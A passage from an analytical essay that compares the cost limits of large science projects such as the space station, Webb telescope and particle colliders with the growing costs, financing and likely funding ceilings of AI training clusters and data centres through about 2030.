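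Russia joined later that year. It had long experience with space stations, and the Clinton administration wanted to give Russian rocket engineers peaceful work. In June 1994 the same House voted 278 to 155 against another attempt to end the station. Foreign policy was probably a large part of the reason, though the cheaper design and the administration's lobbying may also have changed some votes.

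The $17.4 billion plan did not last either. After further overruns, NASA dropped an American living module and a lifeboat in the early 2000s. The station kept its laboratories, including those from Europe and Japan, but had a crew of only three for longer than planned.

NASA's inspector general calculated in 2014 that the United States had spent almost $75 billion on the International Space Station, including about $31 billion for shuttle flights. This total includes years of operating costs, which a collider's construction cost leaves out, but the station clearly cost far more to build than the LHC. NASA has kept people on board continuously for more than 25 years.

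### How projects got past the usual limit

Past spending helped some projects more than others. NASA had spent more than a third of the Webb telescope's expected total cost when the House committee tried to end it, while the Super Collider was cancelled with less than a fifth spent. Finishing the telescope would therefore have cost less. But the space station survived by only one vote after $11 billion of spending, which suggests that past spending was not enough to protect it.

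The space station's jobs were spread across many districts, and ITER's contracts are spread in a similar way across Europe. This won support for both projects, but it also made them harder to manage and meant that parts made in many places had to fit together.

Foreign partners help most when they join early and have work of their own to lose. ITER's members, unlike the Super Collider's hoped-for partners, signed a treaty before construction started. The space station already had European, Japanese and Canadian partners when it narrowly survived a vote in Congress in June 1993, so partners alone did not guarantee votes. Russia's later entry gave Congress a new diplomatic reason to continue the project.

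The size of the parent budget also mattered. At $2.1 billion a year, the station would have taken about 15 per cent of NASA's budget in 1993. Webb's $530 million was only about 3 per cent of NASA's budget in 2012, but it was nearly as much as the agency spent on all its other astronomy. NASA could take some of the extra money from other programmes, but the American particle physics budget was too small to cover the Super Collider in that way.

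None of this suggests a fixed ceiling for every field. Governments accepted total costs ranging from under $2 billion for a ground-based telescope to tens of billions for the space station. The limit depended on who was paying, what else they wanted from the project and how much they had to provide each year.

### The projects nobody remembers

Comparing only famous projects makes cost ceilings look easier to break than they are. Wikipedia's *Extremely large telescope* lists about a dozen designs that were dropped or merged into other projects, including a 50-metre European telescope and several predecessors of the Thirty Meter Telescope. Few people outside astronomy have heard of them. The Superconducting Super Collider is better known partly because construction had begun before it was cancelled.

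The surviving projects also tend to have final costs, while the cancelled ones have only estimates. Webb cost almost $10 billion, but Congress did not have to approve that price at the start. If NASA had asked for the full amount in 2002, the telescope might never have been built.

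## How much does a single AI training cluster cost, and who can pay for it?

The biggest AI sites already cost more than any collider ever built. News reports often confuse three figures. The price of a cluster covers its chips, servers and network, and sometimes the building and power supply. The cost of a training run is only the part of that price that the run uses up, because the chips are then used for other work. A company's capital expenditure is everything it spends in a year on long-lived assets, which for the largest companies includes many data centres and, at Amazon, warehouses.

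### What one training run uses up

A training cluster can cost far more than a training run on it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run cost $40 million, including electricity.

They assumed that chips lose value because newer ones offer more computing for the same money, at a rate that takes away about 28 per cent a year. For a run much shorter than a year, this gives

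cost of the run ≈ value of the chips at the start × 0.32 × length of the run in years

A three-month run on new chips therefore uses up about 8 per cent of their price. GPT-4's run used up only 5 per cent, because its chip model had been on sale for about two years and had already lost nearly half its value.

Developing a model also costs more than its final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that experiments and failed attempts bring the total computing to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they studied most closely, research staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost, and electricity for no more than 6 per cent.

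Across 41 leading models, the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, and the purchase price of the hardware grew at almost the same rate. Extending the trend from GPT-4 put the cost of a run at $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had expected runs in 2024 to cost nearly that much.

Companies have published very little about individual runs since then, so outsiders can't say when one passed $1 billion. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it could easily afford such a run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for training, research and internal use.

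### The largest machines

The research group Epoch AI tracks the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers, which it estimates has grown by a factor of 1.9 a year since 2019. In June 2022 the most expensive was Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with a reported cost of $200 million. Three years later it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an estimated $7 billion of hardware.

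Those two machines alone would imply much faster growth, since a 35-fold rise in three years is about 3.3 times a year. Epoch's lower rate is safer to extrapolate because it describes the leading machines as a group over a longer period. Frontier is also an awkward starting point for a series about training AI because it was built mainly for science.

By late 2026 three American sites were far larger than Colossus had been. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares them by the power available to their computing equipment. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

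| Site | Power for computing, November 2026 | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | $35 billion (May) |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | $35.8 billion (August) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | About $36 billion at typical prices |

The cost of the Memphis site, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), is nearly twice the price of the first stage of CERN's proposed ring. The New Carlisle figure is also Epoch's, reported by Tech Jack Solutions (2026). The Abilene figure is the site's power multiplied by $44 billion per gigawatt, the typical price in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. At that price New Carlisle would cost about $46 billion. Epoch's figure is lower, probably because the site uses Amazon's own chips,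 which cost Amazon less than Nvidia's.

These are prices for whole sites, so they are not comparable with the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus. If hardware makes up the typical share of Colossus 2's cost, it is worth about $24 billion. At the trend rate of 1.9 times a year from June 2025, the hardware cost would have reached only $15 billion by then, so the largest site has grown faster than the trend.

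Another measure gives a similar result. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. If each dollar buys 38 per cent more computing every year, as the 2024 paper assumed, spending on the record site is growing about 2.4-fold a year.

A site can contain more than one training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. SpaceXAI, which owns the chips at Colossus 2, also shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. The price of a site is therefore closer to an upper limit on the cost of a cluster inside it, although developers can also connect several sites for one run. If one developer used every chip at Colossus 2 for three months, the run would cost about $2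 billion by Cottier and colleagues' method.

Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW and a cost of $58 billion early in 2027. Epoch also forecasts that Microsoft's Fairwater site will cost more than $100 billion when complete.

### Could anyone afford the 2030 machine?

If the hardware cost of a single cluster grows 1.9 times a year, it would rise from $7 billion in 2025 to about $170 billion (7 × 1.9⁵) in 2030. With buildings and power equipment in the usual proportion, the whole site would cost about $250 billion. At today's prices, a site that expensive would need nearly 6 GW of power.

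The cost of the largest cluster depends heavily on how fast spending grows. Starting from $24 billion in 2026 and growing 2.4 times a year, the hardware alone would cost about $800 billion in 2030. These figures assume that spending on the largest site continues to grow as it has, and are not forecasts.

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta do much of the building. Their combined capital expenditure was $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). After the third quarter of 2026, their plans for the year totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft's $170 billion appears to be for a year that runs into 2027, so the total does not cover exactly one calendar year.

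A $250 billion site that took two and a half years to build would cost $100 billion a year, about a seventh of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 and a little under half of Amazon's $220 billion. Any of the largest three could pay for it by spending much of its budget on one site. But at the same growth rate, the hardware would cost more than $600 billion by 2032, nearly as much as all four companies planned to spend in 2026. The companies would have to keep increasing their budgets quickly or spend a much larger share of them on the largest cluster.

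The money currently goes to many sites and uses. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. About 35 per cent of Alphabet's spending on computing infrastructure went on data centre buildings, which last much longer than chips.

The companies have said they will spend even more in 2027 but have not given exact figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America estimates as much as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) puts Alphabet's share at more than $300 billion, though the chief financial officer is quoted as promising only a large increase.

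SpaceX, which now includes xAI, may overtake all of them. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, after $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report and links the 2027 figure to the Colossus data centres. If that is accurate, SpaceX plans to spend more on its data centres in 2027 than the 1.9-times trend implies for the largest site in 2030. It would have to raise most of the money, since its record share sale in June brought in about $75 billion.

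### Where the money comes from

Until recently the big technology companies paid for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now spend more than they take in. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent about $162 billion between them, and their combined free cash flow was minus $45 billion, according to Finance.ua. Cash from their operations therefore covered a little over 70 per cent of the spending. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

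Borrowing fills part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and LaC News24 reports that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta also plan to sell shares, worth $85 billion and $95 billion respectively.

Some of the debt does not appear in the companies' own capital expenditure. Meta is paying 20 per cent of the $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are putting up the remaining $33 billion or so. Anthropic was arranging a chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off its balance sheet, according to *Anthropic's S-1* on the investor site Augment, which relied on press reports. Private credit (loans from investment funds instead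 of banks or the bond market) pays for a growing share of such deals, but the funds disclose little, so the total is hard to establish.

Suppliers also invest in their own customers. The chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting Meta's planned sale, according to Finance.ua. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026. Its prospectus provided for another $26 billion from private investors, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). All three sell Anthropic computing power or chips. Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models and compete with them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

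This kind of investment lets a young company order more computing than its sales would support, and much of the money returns to the investing supplier as revenue. The supplier gains from both its sales and its investment if the customer succeeds, but loses the investment and a large customer if it fails. A downturn in AI would therefore be worse for suppliers than their sales figures suggest.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

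In the end, the people and businesses that use AI have to cover these costs. Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence of how close one developer is to that point. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times that of a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55 per cent of revenue, compared with 201 per cent a year before. Only $2.38 billion of the computing spending went on serving customers.

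Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, and by the end of October sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its sales. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (Indian Express, 2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion for computing, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of it conditional. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers have made no such commitments to Anthropic.

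*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion just before the share sale. The proceeds would raise that to nearly $240 billion, enough to pay for the five largest contracts for about two years with no revenue.

Anthropic rents capacity at the Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, which cites SpaceX's filing. Renting lets a developer train on a machine it could never buy, but the owner has to find another tenant if the developer stops paying.

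OpenAI's finances are less certain because it has not published accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports leaked 2025 figures of $13.07 billion in revenue, $34 billion in costs and a $20.92 billion operating loss, and says the Financial Times verified them. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors.

According to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year and would reach $70 billion by the end of December (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

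Forecasts of OpenAI's cash burn, its spending minus its income, are older and less reliable. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that the company expected to burn about $115 billion by the end of 2029. OpenAI has not published its own forecast, and the reported one predates most of the company's recent growth in revenue and computing contracts, so the true figure could be well above or below it.

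### When might funding slow the growth?

A common benchmark for the most anyone would spend on a training run is 1 per cent of American GDP, which was $233 billion in 2021. An extrapolation made in early 2023 from the costs of 124 AI systems had the cost of a run reaching that sum in 2032. Its author expected growth to slow, and gave a best guess of 2040, with a range from 2033 to 2062. At Cottier and colleagues' growth rate of 2.4 times a year, starting from GPT-4, the cost would reach the benchmark in 2033.

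The benchmark of 1 per cent of GDP is of limited use because it applies to the cost of a run, and the cluster costs far more. If a three-month run uses up 8 per cent of a cluster's price, a $233 billion run would need about $2.9 trillion of hardware. Funders would reach the limit of what they could spend on a cluster long before a run cost 1 per cent of GDP. The four companies' total capital expenditure already exceeds 2 per cent of American GDP, although some of it pays for sites in other countries.

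Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, makes a more careful argument in *Slowdown After 2028*. Spending on the leading training systems has grown about sixfold every two years, close to Cottier and colleagues' rate, and chips' computing per dollar has about doubled over each such period. Together these have raised training compute about 12-fold every two years, or roughly 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028.

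On that trend, a leading system in 2028 would draw 5 GW and cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion for chips and servers. The next, in 2030, would cost more than $1 trillion. Nesov doubts that anyone will pay for it unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. If spending stops growing, compute will grow only as chips improve. At one doubling every two years, another 2,000-fold increase would take 11 doublings, or 22 years, so he doesn't expect it until around 2050.

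One objection from Nesov's readers was that the money does not all have to come at once. He agrees that a developer renting a $200 billion system might pay only about $45 billion a year, and that later generations of chips could go into existing buildings. He calculates that this would support about twice as much computing for the same money. That equals two years of progress in chips, so it moves his date only slightly.

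Another reader thought the slowdown could be worse than Nesov expects, because chip makers improve their products faster when customers spend more. He replied that new chip technology takes many years to reach the market, so the benefits of this decade's spending may arrive in the 2030s. He saw little evidence either way on how much spending speeds up improvement.

Nesov's argument depends most on what counts as enough commercial success. When he wrote it in 2025, a developer paying $45 billion a year in rent was a distant prospect. By October 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, and it had signed contracts for more than twice that rent. The machine he expects for 2028 therefore looks affordable, but a $1 trillion machine in 2030 does not, unless revenue again grows several times over.

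Investors have also started to resist. In late October 2026, the day after several of the four companies reported their results, the four lost about $900 billion of market value, including $500 billion at Alphabet. The results showed fast growth in cloud sales, so investors were probably reacting more to cash flow than to weak demand. Three weeks later, investors still bought all the shares Anthropic offered, at a higher price than it had first suggested. They seem willing to pay for AI, but less willing to let established companies spend all their profits on it.

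Growth in training compute can also slow while funding keeps growing. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. The company has published neither figure, so this is based on outside estimates. GPT-4.5 improved mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI could get more improvement per dollar by training a smaller model further on problems that require reasoning. Clusters kept growing because developers also needed chips for experiments and for customers, so a model trained with less compute than its predecessor is poor evidence that money has run out.

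### Power and chips

Supply can be a limit as well as money, and a shortage of computing capacity caused the clearest delay in late 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, below the $50 billion it had planned, because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity, according to its finance chief, Amy Hood. Anthropic's prospectus describes a similar shortage, with customers wanting more computing than the company can get.

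Electricity is a small part of the cost. Running a 5 GW site for a year at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $5.7 billion, compared with $200 billion to build it. The difficulty is connecting to the grid quickly. At Colossus 2, xAI installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch suggests it may have done so because it could get approval there sooner.

Companies short of power or chips keep their plans and spend the money later, as Microsoft intends to do with the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027, while companies short of money cancel orders that suppliers were ready to deliver. By the end of October, none of the four had cut its plans for lack of money, and Amazon and Alphabet had promised to spend more.

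## How far does the comparison between colliders and AI clusters hold?

Writers on AI have for years compared its costs with those of big science, mostly in passing. The most detailed comparison is in Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), a Georgetown University policy brief. They extrapolated a trend in which the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and priced that compute at Google's rental rates for its AI chips. On that trend, a single run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion American fusion laboratory, in October 2022. It would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, which they put at $13.25 billion, in May 2023, and more than the annual output of the United States in June 2026. They judged even the Higgs figure "improbable in the near term", so the trend had to break within two or three years.

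The trend did break. GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million, a few hundred times less than the trend implied for early 2023. But a run uses up only a small part of a cluster's price, while a collider's price is that of the whole machine, so the cluster is the fairer comparison. Companies have since spent far more on clusters than the Higgs benchmark. The Colossus 2 site in Memphis had cost about $36 billion by August 2026, nearly three times the figure Lohn and Musser used for the Higgs search.

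Other writers have used big science to support opposite conclusions. In *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that AI budgets were "still trivial in terms of Big Science" and that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction rather than money. Gwern lists a news report on CERN's plan for a €21 billion collider in the bibliography but does not work out the comparison. In *Beyond the Plateau* (October 2025), Willems predicted that progress in general will flatten, and cited the next accelerator as a machine that people could build but might never pay for.

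Several other works discuss related topics but don't compare the costs of colliders and AI clusters. *Scaling Laws of Particle Accelerators* uses a phrase from AI research to describe the Livingston plot. AI Impacts studied accelerators to learn how suddenly technologies improve. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compares the fourfold annual growth in training compute with the spread of mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing, all of which grew more slowly even in their fastest years.

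### Combining machines

Two colliders cannot combine their energies. A heavy particle appears only if a single collision has enough energy to make it, so two 14 TeV rings cannot replace one 28 TeV ring. Physicists can pool the data from both, but by Shiltsev and Zimmermann's rule, doubling the number of collisions raises the mass within reach by only about 12 per cent.

Computing power does add up across machines. Developers usually give many copies of a model different parts of the training data, then combine what the copies have learned after every step. Lockwood (2026) explains in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that a run lasting a month on 10,000 chips can therefore finish in about three days on 100,000. The copies have to exchange large amounts of data, which is easy inside one building and much harder between distant cities. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting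 each site train for many steps between exchanges, but the copies then become less alike.

Companies have already trained models this way. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model in several data centres at once, but it did not publish how much efficiency it lost. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it had improved by reinforcement learning on computers scattered around the world. Reinforcement learning suits distant machines because each can work through practice problems alone and send back only the results. But INTELLECT-2 was small and started from a model that another company had already trained. According to Lockwood, Microsoft has said that it intends to train across its Fairwater sites in different regions.

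Splitting a training run across several sites avoids the limits on power and land at any one site. It reduces the cost much less, because a run that needs $200 billion of chips needs them wherever they are. The saving comes from reusing chips that a company has already bought for other work, whereas collider builders can reuse only injectors and tunnels.

Lockwood goes further and argues that developers no longer need ever larger clusters. He helped run Microsoft's largest training machines and now works for VAST, a company that sells data systems for AI. From records of a couple of dozen recent training runs, he concludes that developers prefer to train mid-sized models for hours or days on mid-sized clusters. A run that goes wrong then wastes hours instead of weeks, and engineers do not have to watch it around the clock for months. He thinks companies are finishing the biggest clusters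 mainly because they planned them before they learned this.

If he is right, a cost ceiling on single clusters would hold back AI much less than the ceiling on colliders held back particle physics. But his sample is small, and he admits that part of his account is extrapolation. Old plans also do not explain why Amazon and Alphabet promised in late 2026 to spend even more in 2027, although much of that money will go to serving customers.

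### The cost of each unit

Colliders stopped getting much cheaper per unit of energy. Panofsky's 1983 figure of $250 per MeV of collision energy is about $680 in 2021 dollars. Roser and colleagues estimate $300 to $500 per MeV for a 100 TeV proton machine, excluding contingency and inflation during construction. The cost per MeV has therefore fallen by one or two per cent a year, though the later figure is for a machine that nobody has built.

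In his 2014 cost model, Shiltsev worked out how cheap a new technology would have to be to revive the earlier growth in collider energy. His target was a 100 TeV machine about 10 kilometres long that drew 100 MW and cost $10 billion. The tunnel and power supply would take $2 billion each, leaving $6 billion for the accelerating parts, less than a third of what his formula gives for superconducting magnets. Acceleration in plasma or crystals could in principle fit 100 TeV into that length, but he put its cost at 30 to 100 times the target or more.

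Computing has become cheaper much faster. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the cost of two generations of Nvidia chips, including each chip's share of servers, networks and buildings. The older chip cost about $45,000 and performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. The newer one costs about $55,000 and performs 2.5 times as many, so the price of the same computing fell by half in two years. Computing per dollar therefore grew about 1.4 times a year, close to the long-run trend Epoch AI has measured.

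Such trends can pause. In early 2022 Lohn and Musser found that cloud companies had not cut their prices for AI chips for several years. Nvidia's newest chip at the time did only 5 per cent more full-precision arithmetic per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. It trained models two to three times faster mostly because it used less precise numbers, and engineers can reduce precision only so far before a model's performance suffers.

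Better training methods have lowered costs even more than better chips have. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months over the previous decade. Together with cheaper chips, that cuts the cost of reaching that level almost fourfold each year. Physicists have made similar progress in analysing collisions, but better analysis can only partly replace higher energy. *Scaling Laws of Particle Accelerators* argues that machine learning may find hints of a new particle in the LHC's existing data, but that physicists would still need a more energetic collider to claim its discovery.

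AI clusters have become more expensive even as computing has become cheaper, because budgets have grown faster than chips have improved. Based on the figures in *Slowdown After 2028*, rising budgets accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in the computing power of leading training systems, measured on a logarithmic scale. Colliders relied more on new technology in their best decades, so in this respect AI is more exposed to a cost ceiling than they were.

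If spending stopped growing, the doubling time of that computing power would nearly quadruple, from under seven months to about two years. The doubling time of collision energy also nearly quadrupled after the Tevatron, but the match is a coincidence.

### Gradual gains and thresholds

A collider cannot make a particle if its energy is even slightly too low. *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (Wolchover, 2026) describes how the LHC has found no new physics since the Higgs boson, so nobody can tell governments whether the next particle lies at 20 TeV or 20,000 TeV.

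More compute improves a language model gradually. Gwern uses a formula that OpenAI's researchers fitted to their models in 2020:

prediction error ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the training compute, measured in days of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 10 per cent, and a thousand times the compute cuts it by about 28 per cent. These improvements are small for the money spent, but they are predictable, so a company can estimate them before it pays.

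The formula does not predict what a smaller error is worth. GPT-3 had about half the error of its predecessor and could do things nobody had trained it to do. GPT-4.5 was much less successful. Lockwood notes that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for it as for the company's ordinary model and withdrew it within months. He infers from the price that each copy needed about 120 chips, compared with eight for the ordinary model. Customers preferred a cheaper model that reasoned better. Buyers can therefore set their own threshold, since an improved model may still not be good enough to cover its cost.

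AI developers may also run short of text, which money cannot easily buy. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the most efficient use of a $140 billion training system could take 1,400 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. The largest public collection of web pages held about 240 trillion before 2023, much of it of poor quality. Developers can repeat good text several times, but the benefit shrinks with each repetition. They can also spend the compute on reinforcement learning, video or model-written text. The estimate applies to one kind of training and assumes a design that needs especially large amounts of data, so the supply of text is a weaker limit on AI than synchrotron radiation is on electron energies.

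### Who pays, and what they get back

CERN publishes its discoveries, so a country that paid nothing for the LHC learned of the Higgs boson at the same time as the countries that paid for it. That is a good reason for governments, rather than companies, to fund colliders. An AI company sells access to its models and can keep the methods behind them secret, so its investors may be willing to spend more on one machine than any science ministry would.

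Competition could take away much of that payoff. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, argues that companies are building "more or less the same product". He thinks this has led to price wars and thin or negative margins, and that the race to build more computing will eventually reach a limit.

Anthropic's accounts do not fit that description well so far. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 15 per cent of its revenue on computing to serve customers, which left a large margin on sales. It made a loss because it spent far more on training and research. Marcus may still be right about the future, since Anthropic has to keep spending on new models to stay ahead of cheaper rivals.

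Rivalry also makes each funder willing to pay more, and competition with Europe helped launch the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. But a collider at the energy frontier only ever had two or three possible sponsors, and when Congress withdrew, no one took the project over. By contrast, at least five American companies can each afford one of today's largest AI sites, and if one of them gives up, another can buy its chips or hire its staff.

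That makes a sudden stop less likely, but it divides the money among separate clusters, whereas CERN's members fund one machine together. Companies that pooled their budgets could afford a cluster several times larger than any of them could alone, but they would lose the advantage over one another that they are paying for. The companies are also less independent than they look, because they borrow from many of the same lenders and buy chips from the same few suppliers.

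Governments have begun to take part in AI cluster projects. In a 2025 list, Epoch AI classes several planned sites as joint public and private projects, including a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and a 1 GW campus in France. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference in late 2025 that the industry might need a government loan guarantee. She soon said the company was not seeking one. Public money would raise the cost ceiling, but it could also bring yearly funding votes like those that ended the Super Collider.

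### Reuse and build time

A data centre can earn money from the day a training run ends, by answering customers' questions or renting out its chips. Its owner can also use part of the site before the rest is built. Epoch AI lists three phases for the Stargate site at Abilene, with 100,000 chips in the first, 200,000 more in the second and 400,000 of a newer type in the third. A collider's ring has to be complete before the beam can go round it, so physicists got no collisions for the $2 billion spent on the unfinished Super Collider.

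On the other hand, collider parts last much longer. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which opened in 1959, still supplies the LHC, and the tunnel dug for LEP in the 1980s will be in use until 2041. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI chips lose about half their value in a little over two years. Only the building and the power supply are useful for the next generation. A collider builder can save a large part of the price by waiting for an old tunnel to become available, while a company that wants to stay at the AI frontier has to buy most of its machine again every few years.

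Building a data centre takes a few years instead of decades. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023 and expected to finish it in 2026. The LHC took 15 years from approval to its first 7 TeV collisions. A short build gives funders less time to change their minds and lets designers learn from each machine before they plan the next.

This advantage shrinks as the sites grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company needs about six months to obtain up to $1 billion of chips, one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years for a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion. Beyond that, chip makers have to enlarge their factories. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, even if investors would pay for it.

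### Applying Shiltsev's rule to AI

The four largest AI investors planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That would pay for 38 or 39 copies of the first stage of the Future Circular Collider at CERN's price of about $19 billion, or 15 to 19 copies if American accounting roughly doubles that price. At that rate, the four companies would spend $19 billion in less than ten days, while CERN would need about 12 years to spend the same amount.

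None of them spends its whole budget on one site, however, and none controls the others' money. Shiltsev's rule for colliders can deal with this, because it asks how much one field can give to one machine:

ceiling = yearly budget × share for one machine × years of construction

For particle physics this gives his figure of $10 billion. For an AI company, the yearly budget can be $200 billion, slightly less than Amazon's plan for 2026. Construction can take two years, because Nvidia releases a major new generation of chips about that often. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* makes the same assumption and allows a single training system to use all of two years' spending.

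The share of a company's spending that goes to one site is the hardest number to choose. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost $35 billion, about 8 per cent of two years' spending at the company's 2026 rate. The cost of SpaceX's Colossus 2 should reach $58 billion early in 2027, a third of two years' spending at the company's 2026 rate of $88 billion a year. The table therefore uses a tenth, a third and the whole budget.

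The dates in the table are based on the $36 billion that Colossus 2 had cost by August 2026 and on the assumption that the cost of the most expensive site grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, the trend that Epoch AI found for hardware. Each date is the year in which that site would cost more than a single company could spend on it. The columns differ in how fast the company's budget grows, which over several years depends mostly on its revenue.

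| Share of two years' budget | Ceiling in 2026 | Budget flat | Budget up 20% a year | Budget up 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $40 billion | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| A third | $133 billion | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| All of it | $400 billion | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 |

Doubling the share postpones the ceiling by about 13 months if the budget is flat, and by more than two years if the budget grows 40 per cent a year. If the cost of the largest site grows by a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 1.9, the dates in the middle row become 2028, 2028 and 2029.

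Some of the dates assume an enormous company. In the middle row, one company would have to spend about $850 billion a year by 2030 to delay the ceiling until then. In the bottom right corner, it would have to spend about $2.8 trillion.

There has been no ceiling so far because budgets have kept up with costs. The four companies' combined spending grew by a factor of 1.84 in 2025 and about 1.77 in 2026, almost as fast as the cost of the leading hardware. The forecasts of $1 trillion to $1.163 trillion for 2027 imply growth of roughly 40 to 60 per cent. If they are right, the largest site will start to take a bigger share of its owner's budget, unless growth in the site's cost slows as well.

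The projection in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leads to a similar conclusion. It puts the leading system of 2030 at two million chips, 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware. Adding buildings and power equipment in the usual proportion would bring the cost of the site to nearly $300 billion. That is more than a third of two years' spending at today's rate, but well below the total.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now borrow about 30 per cent of what they spend. If lenders stopped supplying that money and budgets fell to match, the ceiling in the flat-budget scenario would arrive about half a year earlier.

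Revenue affects the ceiling more directly for a developer that rents. Anthropic's computing budget was 55 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If it put that whole share into renting one $200 billion system, at Nesov's price of $45 billion a year, it would need $82 billion of annual revenue, almost exactly the yearly rate its sales had reached in October. If it kept two-thirds of the budget for customers, experiments and other models, it would need about $245 billion. A $1 trillion system would take $410 billion of revenue in the first case and $1.2 trillion in the second.

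These sums leave out several factors that don't apply to colliders. A company could rent part of a machine to others, sell shares to pay for it, or spread a run over older sites. It could also decide that a smaller machine would earn more. The calculation gives the point at which funders would have to change their habits, but it does not predict that they will refuse.

### What would make AI clusters more like colliders?

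Slower revenue growth would do the most to make the comparison hold. If sales levelled off, AI companies would face flat budgets and ever more expensive machines, as particle physicists do. Even growth of 40 per cent a year, which would be excellent for most companies, would be too slow to support a cost that nearly doubles every year.

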